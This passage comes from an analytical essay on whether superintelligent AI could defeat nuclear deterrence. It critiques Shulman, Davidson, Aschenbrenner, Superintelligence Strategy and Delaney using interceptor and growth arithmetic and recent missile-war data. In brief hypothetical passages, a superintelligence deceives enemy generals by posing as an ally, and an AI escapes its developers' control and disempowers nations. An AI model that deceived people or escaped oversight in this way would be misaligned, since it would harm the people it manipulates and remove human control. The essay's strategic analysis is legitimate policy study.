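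This assumes the rival does nothing, but it may be automating too. Suppose it builds 60 missiles a year and begins the same kind of growth one year after the leader. With yearly doubling, it would have about 31,000 missiles by the end of the tenth year, and the leader would have about 20 interceptors per missile instead of 1,000. With monthly doubling, the rival would have only two months of growth by the end of the fourteenth month, giving it about 675 missiles, and the leader would have more than 1,200 interceptors per missile.

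If the leader and follower start from the same size and follow the same path, a lead of L with a doubling time of T makes the leader's output 2^(L/T) times the follower's.

| Doubling time | Ratio after a one-year lead | Ratio after a two-year lead | Lead needed for about 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 4 | 10 years |
| 6 months | 4 | 16 | 5 years |
| 2 months | 64 | 4,096 | 20 months |
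| 1 month | 4,096 | about 17 million | 10 months |

At Binder's yearly rate, a lead of one or two years would help in a conventional war but would not produce thousands of interceptors for every new missile. A thousandfold advantage would require output to double about every two and a half months with a two-year lead, or about every five weeks with a one-year lead. Shulman's "one or two years" therefore depends on growth close to the fastest rates he considers, unless the rival fails to automate at all or interceptors become much cheaper than missiles.

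A government could beat these schedules for a while by moving existing factories to weapons production, as the United States did in the 1940s. But neither the economy nor the arsenal could keep doubling indefinitely. Shulman puts human energy use at about 10^13 watts and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17. Capturing 5 to 10 percent of that sunlight would supply one or two thousand times what people use now, enough for only about ten doublings on Earth. A leader doubling every month would reach that limit within a year, and then its rivals could start to catch up.

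### Outgrowing a rival without attacking it

That limit is one reason Shulman discusses space. A leader could send self-copying machines to the Moon and the asteroids, and to parts of the oceans that no state owns. If the machines doubled 12 times in a year, the leader would have 4,096 times as many by the time a rival one year behind had the same technology. The rival could then copy every design and still be permanently poorer, because the leader would hold the resources. Shulman thinks a government might have fewer moral qualms about this than about disarming another country.

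Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), also by Davidson, examines how one country could come to dominate the world economy without any aggression. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson argues that AGI would make growth speed up as an economy gets larger, since output could buy more AI and robot labour, which would produce more output. His simple model is

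**Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)**

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Take two countries that start with 60 and 40 percent of world output. When the first has grown tenfold, the second has grown only two and a half times, and the first has about 86 percent of the total. When the first has grown a hundredfold, it has about 98 percent. Output in this equation eventually becomes infinite, so at best it describes a period before natural limits take hold.

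The United States has about 25 percent of world output, so if all other countries traded with each other, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and Davidson thinks an early lead in AI could get the United States there alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. Multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight takes it from 1:3 to 8:3, or a share of about 73 percent. The calculation uses the ratio because a 25 percent share cannot itself rise eightfold.

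The leader would also have to manage without some of its suppliers. No country can make advanced chips alone, for example. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Davidson thinks a government might accept this, or cut its ties gradually, if growth was about to become extremely fast.

He finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Other countries can copy what the leader had to discover, which is partly how Japan and China caught up with richer countries in the twentieth century. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 built on American training techniques. Rivals can train their own systems on the answers of any AI sold to the public, and they can buy a robot and take it apart.

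Davidson also expects the leader's own companies to spread the technology. An American company with a superintelligent AI would want to sell the AI's services wherever there were factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. It might show a German manufacturer how to make advanced robots in its existing plants, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. Washington could ban such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and perhaps lose customers to Chinese competitors.

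He concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the world if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, but he does not know whether any country would. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc extending its chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized control of the American government might also try. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and MacAskill, also raises the possibility that authoritarian states could win the industrial race even after losing the race to AGI.

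A member of a winning bloc would have to worry about being excluded next, as Bostrom's conspirators did. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could forbid a breakaway.

None of this shows how to overcome a nuclear arsenal. Davidson explicitly sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop one from pulling ahead. A country that had fallen to 1 percent of world output could still have several hundred warheads. In the podcast, he and MacAskill discuss the idea that twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. But the United States has had far more than twice Russia's output for decades. The extra output would have to produce technology that the rival could neither copy nor counter, and Davidson is unsure whether a leader could prevent its technology from spreading.

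### What a rival could do before it was outgrown

A rival would notice a country building hundreds of thousands of interceptors and the factories to make them. In the slow version of the interceptor example, the leader has only 31 interceptors for each of the original 600 missiles after five years, and the rival can use that time to build more missiles or different ones. A contributor to the online discussion *Will nuclear ICBMs in their current form be obsolete soon?* imagines about 100,000 cheap interceptor drones protecting every city and silo in the United States or China, but expects deterrence to return once the attacker has enough cruise missiles and hypersonic gliders, which can outmanoeuvre cheap interceptors.

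In the fast version, the leader has 85 interceptors per missile after ten months and more than 1,000 four months later. A rival would struggle to design and deploy a new weapon in that time. The rival might not recognise the danger, since the same robots and factories can make houses or missiles. Shulman says a country could quickly switch to military production once it had the industry, so the rival would have to decide how to respond before it saw the weapons.

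The rival could threaten war while its arsenal still worked. It might demand that the leader stop building factories or share the technology, and raise the risk of nuclear war if the leader refused. The threat has a weakness, because carrying it out would invite the rival's own destruction, and the leader could expand gradually so that no single factory seemed worth a war. But a government that expected to lose its deterrent permanently might run risks it would otherwise avoid. The threat would also be most credible early on, before the leader had any protection. The leader would therefore have to get through the most dangerous period with its cities still exposed, and neither Binder's growth rates nor Davidson's model addresses how it could do so.

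Wiblin suggested to Shulman that a country might regard a rival's industrial take-off as almost a hostile act. Shulman agreed that this was among the biggest obstacles to managing advanced AI, and proposed a deal between the great powers. He argued that if nobody knows who will win, each side probably fears being helpless more than it wants to dominate, so all of them could gain from an agreement to prevent either outcome. He thought such an agreement could slow growth significantly, but doubted that ordinary regulation would, because a country that refused the robots would fall far behind others in wealth and strength.

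In the Patel interview, Shulman said that a country with a lead of one or two years could put off building robot armies and still have time to build them later. The pressure to take risks would grow as its rivals caught up. He wanted governments to negotiate the terms and set up ways of checking compliance years in advance, because they might not have time during a very fast expansion.

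## Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness (2024)

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) argues that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent through both new inventions and mass production. Aschenbrenner had been a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. The essay runs to more than 150 pages, but its case about nuclear weapons takes up only three paragraphs of the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. Aschenbrenner thanks Shulman for "formative discussions", and both men describe thousands of interceptors for each missile and huge numbers of tiny drones, so their agreement on these points is probably not independent.

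### How a short lead becomes a long one

Aschenbrenner thought that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher, which is roughly what he meant by AGI. Hundreds of millions of copies might then make a decade of progress in AI algorithms in a year, producing superintelligence by the end of the 2020s. Billions of superintelligent researchers would then work on robots, weapons and everything else, and he expected them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

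At that speed, a year's work produces at least ten years of ordinary progress. If a rival continues at the ordinary pace for two years before speeding up, the leader ends up about 18 years ahead. If the rival takes three years, the lead is about 27 years. These leads are close to the 20 to 30 years that Aschenbrenner thinks separated the American-led coalition from Iraq in 1991. By the same arithmetic, a six-month lead would grow to only four or five years, so he needs a different argument for short leads.

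Aschenbrenner argues that a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from far better AI. The first superintelligences might shut down an older military by hacking it, use small drones to threaten every enemy leader and their family, or design a disease and withhold the cure. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview from the same month, he adds that a superintelligence might manipulate the opposing generals by claiming to be on their side. Hacking could stop a launch order, while the threats and deception belong to the political route. He does not explain how any of these methods would work on a submarine crew that already has its orders.

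### The four mechanisms

The first mechanism is better sensors. Aschenbrenner thinks improved sensor networks and analysis could locate "even the quietest current nuclear submarines", as well as mobile missile launchers. An attacker would still have to hit every submarine before it fired. In the interview, he says millions or billions of mosquito-sized drones would "take out" the submarines. He does not say how drones that small would cross an ocean or damage a submarine's hull.

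The second mechanism also uses drones, which in the essay are the size of mice and slip behind enemy lines to "locate, sabotage, and decapitate" the nuclear forces. Sabotage would destroy the weapons, and decapitation would stop the launch order. This seems more plausible on land, where a small machine might cut a cable or damage a truck's engine. But the drones have to stay hidden until all of them are in place. If there are a million, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being found, there is a 63 percent chance that the enemy finds at least one. The enemy might mistake that drone for ordinary spying, or might put its forces on alert.

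The third mechanism is interception. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and targeting to improve missile defence, and robot factories to make thousands of interceptors for each missile. Elsewhere he mentions "invulnerable laser-based missile defense", which would avoid the need to build so many interceptors, but he gives no design for the lasers.

The last is an unknown technology, and his example is "remotely deactivating all the nukes". This could mean disabling the warheads or blocking the order to use them. It is a short version of Bostrom's argument from future inventions, and it has the same weakness that nobody can test it.

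As in Shulman's version, the interceptors only have to stop whatever survives the attacker's first strike. Aschenbrenner concludes that the leader could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties" and would have complete dominance. He therefore claims a disarming capability, invulnerability and a usable advantage, although most of his evidence is about the disarming capability.

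### How confident he was

Aschenbrenner's confidence varies with the claim and the lead he has in mind.

| What he claims | Lead he assumes | His wording |
|---|---|---|
| An advantage like the coalition's over Iraq | One to three years | "could mean" |
| Destroying a rival's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively | Not stated | "it seems likely" |
| Destroying a rival's military power with few casualties | "A couple years" | "simply be no contest" |
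| A decisive advantage during a rapid intelligence explosion | "Mere months" | "plausible" |

Aschenbrenner moves from "it seems likely" to "no contest" with only a list of mechanisms in between. He is more careful in the interview, where he has "some uncertainty on how easy that decisive advantage will be" but is "pretty confident" in the case of a leader that has superintelligence, two years and the robots.

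Aschenbrenner also admits that nobody knows the limits of science or "the many frictions that could slow things down", but he replies that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike advances. That is a good answer for defeating an army, but finding every submarine and stopping every warhead may be much harder. One friction he names is that robots might take a few extra years. Both the drones and the interceptors depend on robot factories, so a delay would give rivals time to respond after learning that superintelligence existed.

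Aschenbrenner thought the United States could have a two-year lead if its AI companies protected their secrets, but he said in the interview that they probably wouldn't. China could then steal the algorithms or a finished AI system and perhaps catch up. The claim he was most confident about therefore depends on a lead that he thought the United States was about to lose.

Aschenbrenner's case against an AI treaty relies on much shorter leads. He argues that nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of weapons, so a country gained little by cheating and building more. A country that cheated on an AI treaty could gain a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months were enough, which he calls only "plausible". But governments might race if they merely feared this was true, and that may be enough to wreck a treaty.

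### The leader would still need deterrence

Aschenbrenner describes a dangerous period after a country has superintelligence but before it has robot factories. The country's data centres are large, fixed targets, and a rival that expects to lose everything has a strong reason to destroy them. He told Patel that the leading country would have to protect them "with the threat of nuclear retaliation", as Eisenhower and Kennedy had protected West Berlin, and called this "a terrible option".

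So the leader would depend on nuclear deterrence while it built the means to defeat it, and until then its rival's nuclear threats would also work.

Aschenbrenner hoped to avoid this by getting so far ahead that China would accept a deal. The United States and its allies would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology. But China would have little reason to accept unless it believed, without a demonstration, that its deterrent was going to fail. If it did believe this, it might attack while it still could. The deal would have to look better to Beijing than either refusing or attacking.

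### The Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, which Shulman also used. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. He reports that the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to guided weapons, stealth, and better sensors and tank sights, all of which Iraqi engineers could have understood.

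The objection to Shulman's use of the war also applies here. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition could win without destroying every target. Iraq kept firing Scud missiles from mobile launchers into the last week of the war, although coalition aircraft were hunting for the launchers. Those launchers resemble Russian or Chinese missile trucks more closely than tanks do.

### Iran's attacks on Israel

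Aschenbrenner's other example is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, two months before he published. He describes the weapons as 300 missiles and repeats the claim that Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of them. The defenders were expecting the attack because it was retaliation for the bombing of Iran's embassy in Damascus, and the weapons carried conventional explosives.

More than half of the weapons Iran launched at Israel in April 2024 were drones. *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, counts about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles. Ballistic missiles are the type most like a nuclear missile, and about nine of them, or 7.5 percent, hit Israel. American officials told reporters that around half of the ballistic missiles had failed in flight, which Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time*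 accepts as possible. If so, only about 60 reached the defences, and about 15 percent of those got through.

Iran learned from the failure. In October 2024 it used only ballistic missiles, coordinated the launches so that Israeli crews had no time to reload, and aimed most of them at a few targets. The Foreign Policy Research Institute counts 44 or 45 hits, including 32 at Nevatim airbase, where only four missiles had got through in April.

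A 12-day war followed in June 2025. Israel's defence ministry said that 86 percent of ballistic missiles were intercepted, according to Binnie's *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted*. Calcalist's *Israel stopped 86% of missiles and 99% of drones in Iran conflict* reports a 99 percent rate against drones, so a combined figure would again have overstated the performance of the missile defences. Ynet's *This is how Iran penetrated Israel's air defenses during the war* cites an analysis by JINSA, a Washington research institute, which found that the share of missiles getting through rose from 8 percent in the first six days to 16 percent in the second half of the war.

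Iran fired about 650 more ballistic missiles at Israel in the 40-day war of 2026. An analyst quoted in The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles* said Israeli statements implied that the defences had stopped about 92 percent by 27 March. But Iran was making more use of cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. JINSA found that the share of missiles hitting populated areas rose from 3 percent in the first two weeks to about 27 percent from 13 to 22 March, according to The Jerusalem Post. Israel was reportedly letting some missiles through to save interceptors.

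The best result came from the United Arab Emirates, which claimed by 10 March to have stopped 99 percent of 393 missiles (Armstrong, 2026, *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war*). Aschenbrenner's figure is therefore within reach for conventional missiles fired by a regional power.

### The same rates with nuclear warheads

In the earlier example, an attacker destroys 95 percent of a 600-warhead arsenal, leaving 30 to intercept. If each warhead's fate is independent, the rates from these wars would give the following results.

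| Share stopped | Where the rate comes from | Warheads expected to arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Aschenbrenner's figure for April 2024 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 92% | Israel, to 27 March 2026 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 86% | Israel, June 2025 | 4.2 | 99% |

Armstrong estimates that Iranian missiles killed about four people in Israel in 2026 for every hundred that arrived. A single nuclear warhead could kill hundreds of thousands in a large city. A defence that let Israel keep fighting could therefore leave several of a country's cities in ruins if the missiles were nuclear, even after its own first strike had been more successful than any military could expect today.

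These rates are not forecasts for a war involving superintelligence. Intercontinental missiles are faster than Iran's and can carry decoys and several warheads each, which makes them harder to intercept. But a superintelligence might design much better defences. An attacker would also choose when to start the war, so its defences could be fully ready, as Israel's were in April 2024.

The 2025 war gives some support to Aschenbrenner's idea of combining the mechanisms. Israeli aircraft hit moving missile trucks and sealed the entrances to tunnels where others were sheltering. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers within a few days. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that Iran could then fire only small, disorganised salvos, which were easier to stop, and never matched the size of its October 2024 attack.

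But Israel had spent more than a year weakening Iran's air defences, and then hunted the launchers for 12 days while Iran kept firing. A nuclear power that was losing its launchers one by one would be under great pressure to use the rest. The 2026 campaign was much larger, with about 10,800 Israeli strikes according to This Is Beirut's *Operation Roaring Lion's Impact*. Even so, American intelligence estimated in November 2026 that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, as Asharq Al-Awsat reports in *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026) adds that Iran was rebuilding its stockpile, so some of these may be new. The officials had low confidence in the estimate because the missiles are hard to track, and a splendid first strike would have to overcome the same problem.

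The wars also exposed a shortage of interceptors, which Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to end. In June 2025, American forces fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors, which destroy missiles high in the atmosphere or just above it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute calculates that this was about a quarter of those the United States had bought since 2010. Each cost $12.7 million, and the 2026 budget funded only 37. By July 2026 the Pentagon was warning about falling stocks of THAAD and the shorter-range Patriot, according to Crissy (2026), in *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause*.

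More interceptors would have helped. *How Did Israel's Missile Defense Perform in the "12-Day War"?* estimates that one of Israel's long-range interceptors has an 80 to 90 percent chance of hitting its target, and that firing two raises the chance above 96 percent. A country with unlimited stocks could fire several at every incoming object, although a common-mode failure could still make them all miss.

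### How people responded

The essay soon had readers in government and technology companies. Pimpale calls it influential, thinks it did much to make decisive strategic advantage a background assumption in AI policy, and notes that Ivanka Trump publicly recommended it. Aalborg University assigned the essay's section on military advantage as required reading for a course. It is less clear how many of these readers accepted the claim about nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute at West Point has published an article that treats an AI "wonder weapon" as possible, but the article quotes a later report on this point.

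Much of the early criticism was about parts of the essay other than its nuclear claims. Kannegieter (2024), in the legal and security publication Lawfare, questioned the assumptions behind the 2027 date. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that framing AI as a contest for national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. The blogger amerex did discuss the nuclear passage in *The AI guys meet national security*, observing that if the first country to reach superintelligence becomes immune to nuclear attack, that seems to permit a first strike by countries trying to stop it.

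The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib replied to Aschenbrenner in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025). They call him one of the few commentators to have addressed the question explicitly. If he is right, they say, the country leading in AI could demand tribute from other countries or annex large parts of the world. But they are unsure that he is, and think arsenals might resist AI because they are so simple. A nuclear bomb needs no computer, and a missile can work with 1950s technology. The weapons aren't connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly, though Goldstein and Salib leave open the possibility of hacking the systems that transmit launch orders. Seawater also carries useful signals, such as a submarine's engine noise, poorly, and better sensors would not change that.

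They also list ways in which a threatened country could adapt:

- It could let more people order a launch, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation.
- It could build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded message to stop it.
- It could hide a stockpile of bombs in a remote place and threaten to detonate them there, causing a nuclear winter. Missile defences would be useless, because nothing would need to fly.

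Each of these makes an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge. They also vary in how well they answer Aschenbrenner. Sharing launch authority is the quickest and might take only a few months, since it mainly requires new orders and procedures. It would help against drones that target leaders, but not against drones that had already sabotaged the missiles. The hidden stockpile defeats interceptors, but only if drones cannot find it, and its owner would have to convince others that it was willing to ruin its own climate along with everyone else's.

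## Superintelligence Strategy and its premise about nuclear retaliation (2025)

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to reach superintelligence first and then offer China a deal. Nine months later, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) took a similar view of what superintelligence could do but concluded that rivals would wreck such a project before it was finished. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI.

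### The superweapons they name

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls a weapon that could give one state a decisive advantage a "superweapon", and describes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. The paper's examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy, which is close to what Bostrom meant by a decisive strategic advantage.

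They suggest five ways to reach the second level.

| Capability | Their wording | Source they cite for it |
|---|---|---|
| A "transparent ocean" that reveals nuclear submarines | "would threaten submarine stealth" | None |
| Locating every mobile missile launcher | "might be able to" | None |
| A "fog of war machine" that generates elaborate deceptions | "could undermine situational awareness" | A chapter of an academic book |
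| Missile defence that stops any retaliation | a "possibility" | None |
| "Unknown unknowns" | "beyond today's foresight" | None |

The passage's only other citation is to a RAND paper, for the general point that AI could produce strategic surprise. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post announcing the work, Hendrycks (2025) said the list of superweapons mirrored "a recent paper", probably the same RAND paper, which discusses wonder weapons. The list is therefore weak as independent evidence.

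The first two capabilities would find the weapons but not destroy them. An attacker might use deception to hide preparations for a first strike, but a defender could use it to fill the attacker's sensors with fake missile trucks and submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say how many warheads their missile defence would have to stop or how long it would take to build. The last entry on the list is Bostrom's argument from future inventions.

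Their confidence is hard to judge. The paper mostly uses "could" and "might", and gives no probability. In the post, Hendrycks concedes that a strategic monopoly probably requires undermining mutual assured destruction, "a high bar", but in the same paragraph he calls the superweapons "feasible technological advances". Six months later, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) wrote that a state with sole access to superintelligence "might even undermine nuclear deterrence altogether" and, by the end of that paragraph, that it "would likely have the power to completely dominate its rivals".

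*Superintelligence Strategy* moves from "might" to "likely" because of the speed of invention. It argues that the ability to develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else matters more than any specific weapon. This is a reason to expect a large lead in military technology, but it doesn't establish whether any of that technology would stop every submarine.

### The conquistadors and the Aztecs

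Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country with the only superintelligence might overpower its rivals as completely as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. The comparison is a poor guide to conflict with a nuclear-armed rival, because the Aztecs had no way to attack Spain. The Spanish also had help from disease and local allies.

The Aztecs could hurt the Spaniards in Mexico. In 1520 they drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men, but he came back the next year and took the city. Spain could bear losses like that. The Spanish king would have faced a very different decision if the Aztecs had been able to destroy Seville and Toledo on the day their capital fell, even with a primitive weapon.

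The comparison fits subnuclear dominance well, and it may also convey how helpless a government would feel against weapons it did not understand. It would support the claim of a strategic monopoly only if the weaker side had been able to destroy the stronger side's cities and superior technology had taken that ability away.

### What the leader gains if deterrence holds

Goldstein and Salib published their article three weeks after *Superintelligence Strategy* and complained in it that discussions of military AGI generally left out nuclear deterrence. They used OpenAI's definition of AGI, which sets a lower bar than superintelligence and is roughly a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

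Besides the threats from drones, better sensors and hacking, *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI could help an attacker assassinate the American president. As far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch, so an assassination might leave the country unable to retaliate until it was clear who had taken over.

They don't estimate how likely any of this is. They think AGI might easily defeat nuclear arsenals, but that it is "far from obvious" that it would. In their view, the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underestimate how much it could change the world, and the second most common is to imagine a godlike AI for which no task is too hard.

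The main argument is that if AGI defeats nuclear deterrence, it endangers everyone, whoever wins the race, because threatened countries will take great risks to keep their arsenals usable. If deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world but could still gain a lot. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States did not have enough at stake to risk a Russian counterstrike. In such a conflict, the side with better conventional forces can generally expect to win, and AGI could make one side's forces much better.

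If the United States lost the race, it could therefore still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it probably couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Goldstein and Salib expect that the winner might start many more proxy wars without substantially raising the risk of all-out nuclear war. They may be too optimistic about that risk, because a country that keeps losing conventional wars has more reason to make nuclear threats, as NATO did when it feared that Soviet tanks would overrun Western Europe.

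They consider the question among the most important for strategic planning over the next two to five years, and want military and AI experts to study it together.

### Why rivals would not wait

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would act early against a rival's AI project because superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, perhaps by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and want governments to stabilise it by keeping data centres vulnerable, making clear how they would escalate, and allowing inspections.

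The nuclear premise supports only part of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper says a rival's survival is in danger whether the leading state keeps control of its AI or loses it. An AI that escapes control threatens everyone, including countries with perfectly secure submarines, so a government could want to stop the project without worrying about its second strike.

If the leader keeps control, the premise matters much more. A rival with a working arsenal could try to deter even the subnuclear superweapons. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have said they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force, a threat nobody has tested. A country that can make the same threat may lose influence and wars abroad, but it is hard to see how the leader could destroy it unless its arsenal stopped working.

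The argument also depends on nuclear deterrence working in the meantime. If China sabotaged American data centres, it would rely on its nuclear arsenal to limit the American response. The United States would make nuclear threats too. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for nuclear retaliation against a damaging cyberattack, and they think China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. But the missile defence on their list of superweapons would presumably protect data centres as well as cities, so a rival that planned to use missiles would have to do so before the American project succeeded.

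### Does the danger have to be real?

A government decides whether to sabotage a project based on what it believes. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this when they write that a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". As a prediction about rivals, their argument requires only that rivals fear the project, whether or not that fear is justified.

Governments have acted on such fears before. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 because they thought missile defences could make a first strike tempting. Neither side then had a defence that could stop a full-scale attack. The paper also cites a case that supports its argument less well. American officials spent much of 1960 to 1964 considering whether to stop China's nuclear programme by force, but did not attack, even though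 they correctly expected China to get the bomb.

How much fear is enough depends on the kind of sabotage. Let p be the probability a rival puts on the leader's success ending its security, L the loss it would then suffer, and c the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation. If sabotage would certainly stop the project, it is worth doing when

**p > c / L**

Suppose Chinese leaders regard American domination as half as bad as nuclear war. If they think bombing data centres carries a 20 percent chance of nuclear war, they should do it only if they believe the American project has more than a 40 percent chance of ending their security. If a covert cyberattack carries a 0.5 percent chance of nuclear war, the threshold falls to 1 percent. If either kind of sabotage has only a 50 percent chance of working, its threshold doubles. A vague worry about "unknown unknowns" could therefore justify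 hacking, but a government would need a fairly specific and well-supported belief that its deterrent was going to fail before bombing another nuclear power.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends a policy, and the case for that policy depends on whether the fear is correct. If nuclear arsenals would survive, governments that prepare to attack each other's data centres are risking a war to prevent a strategic monopoly that wasn't going to happen. They might do better to protect their submarines and command systems. If the danger is real but nobody believes in it, rivals won't act and the leader gets its monopoly. A reader who recommended Hendrycks's post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, had a related complaint. He felt that the paper presented desired outcomes as inevitable, as if "to make some kind of self-fulfilling prophecy".

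Katzke and Futerman had avoided this difficulty in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) by making a narrower argument. They start from the assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, which might lead the United States to race to build it. They argue that the same assumption implies the race is extremely dangerous, partly because it makes war between great powers more likely. This is an argument against racing for that reason, whether or not the assumption is true.

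### The dispute with Wildeford and Delaney

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticised the premise in the months after the paper appeared, giving three reasons why superintelligence might not lead to world domination. AI might improve too steadily for anyone to get far ahead, and China was then only about six months behind. China might also steal the leading models. Finally, a country without superintelligence could probably harden its nuclear systems enough to keep a credible second strike.

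Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025, mainly to the first point. They argued that once AI does all the research needed to build its successors, a country a few months ahead could leap to superintelligence and leave its rivals far behind. They also said that a state cannot base its security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about this. Their reply is good on the size of the lead in AI and explains why a cautious government would worry, but it does not answer the point about hardening nuclear systems. They expect the leap to take months to years, which may be too short to build new submarines but long enough to change launch procedures or disperse missile trucks.

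### Delaney's probabilities

In December, Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reviewed the whole debate. He works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. Delaney restated the argument as three claims, each depending on those before it, and put a probability on each:

1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
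2. China will then sabotage American AI development, delaying it by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

If the claims hold, two conclusions follow. The descriptive conclusion is that sabotage, or the threat of it, will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Multiplying the three probabilities gives this a likelihood of about 25 percent. The normative conclusion is that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage, and that people should try to bring this about. Delaney does not assign this conclusion a probability, because it depends on factors such as how bad a nuclear war would be and how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe.

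Delaney uses "almost total disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power. He thinks this could happen if an American superintelligence escaped control and disempowered both countries, or if American AI improved very quickly, though a lead of a week would not be enough.

The only reason he lists against the first claim is that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. China can disconnect its command systems from outside networks to block cyberattacks. Tiny drones might temporarily jam missile launchers with small explosions, but he doubts the drones would reach every launcher. He thinks dozens of warheads could survive and that China would probably launch them. That is close to the 30 left over in the earlier example.

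Delaney's 70 percent is his estimate of what China will expect, and it includes the fear that the Americans will lose control of their AI. He gives no probability that superintelligence could actually defeat a nuclear arsenal. He calls the two questions "closely related (but not identical)", since Chinese spies can follow American progress much more easily than anyone can predict its effects.

He also distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which would almost certainly let the United States achieve its aims, from an "overwhelming" one, which would let it do so with negligible losses. If some Chinese nuclear weapons survived, the United States might have a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one, and American cities would still be at risk. A president might then decide that disempowering China was not worth that risk.

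Some readers of the essay thought its 70 percent estimate was too low, and others thought it was too high. One preferred 90 percent, arguing that China wouldn't need to believe in a decisive advantage because its habit of seeking parity would be enough to make it steal from American projects and weaken them. The same reader put the likelihood of low-level sabotage at about 95 percent, but that of direct strikes at only about 20 percent. Another doubted that ageing party officials would take the idea seriously enough to risk a war, especially if Chinese technology companies kept telling them that they were only slightly behind.

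## Nuclear weapons in the scenarios AI 2027 and AI 2040

Hendrycks, Delaney and their critics argued about how governments would react to a rival's superintelligence. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to work this out in *AI 2027*, a story that runs from 2025 to 2030 and has two endings. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who works at the AI Futures Project. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with him for 80,000 Hours, millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the American vice president, JD Vance.

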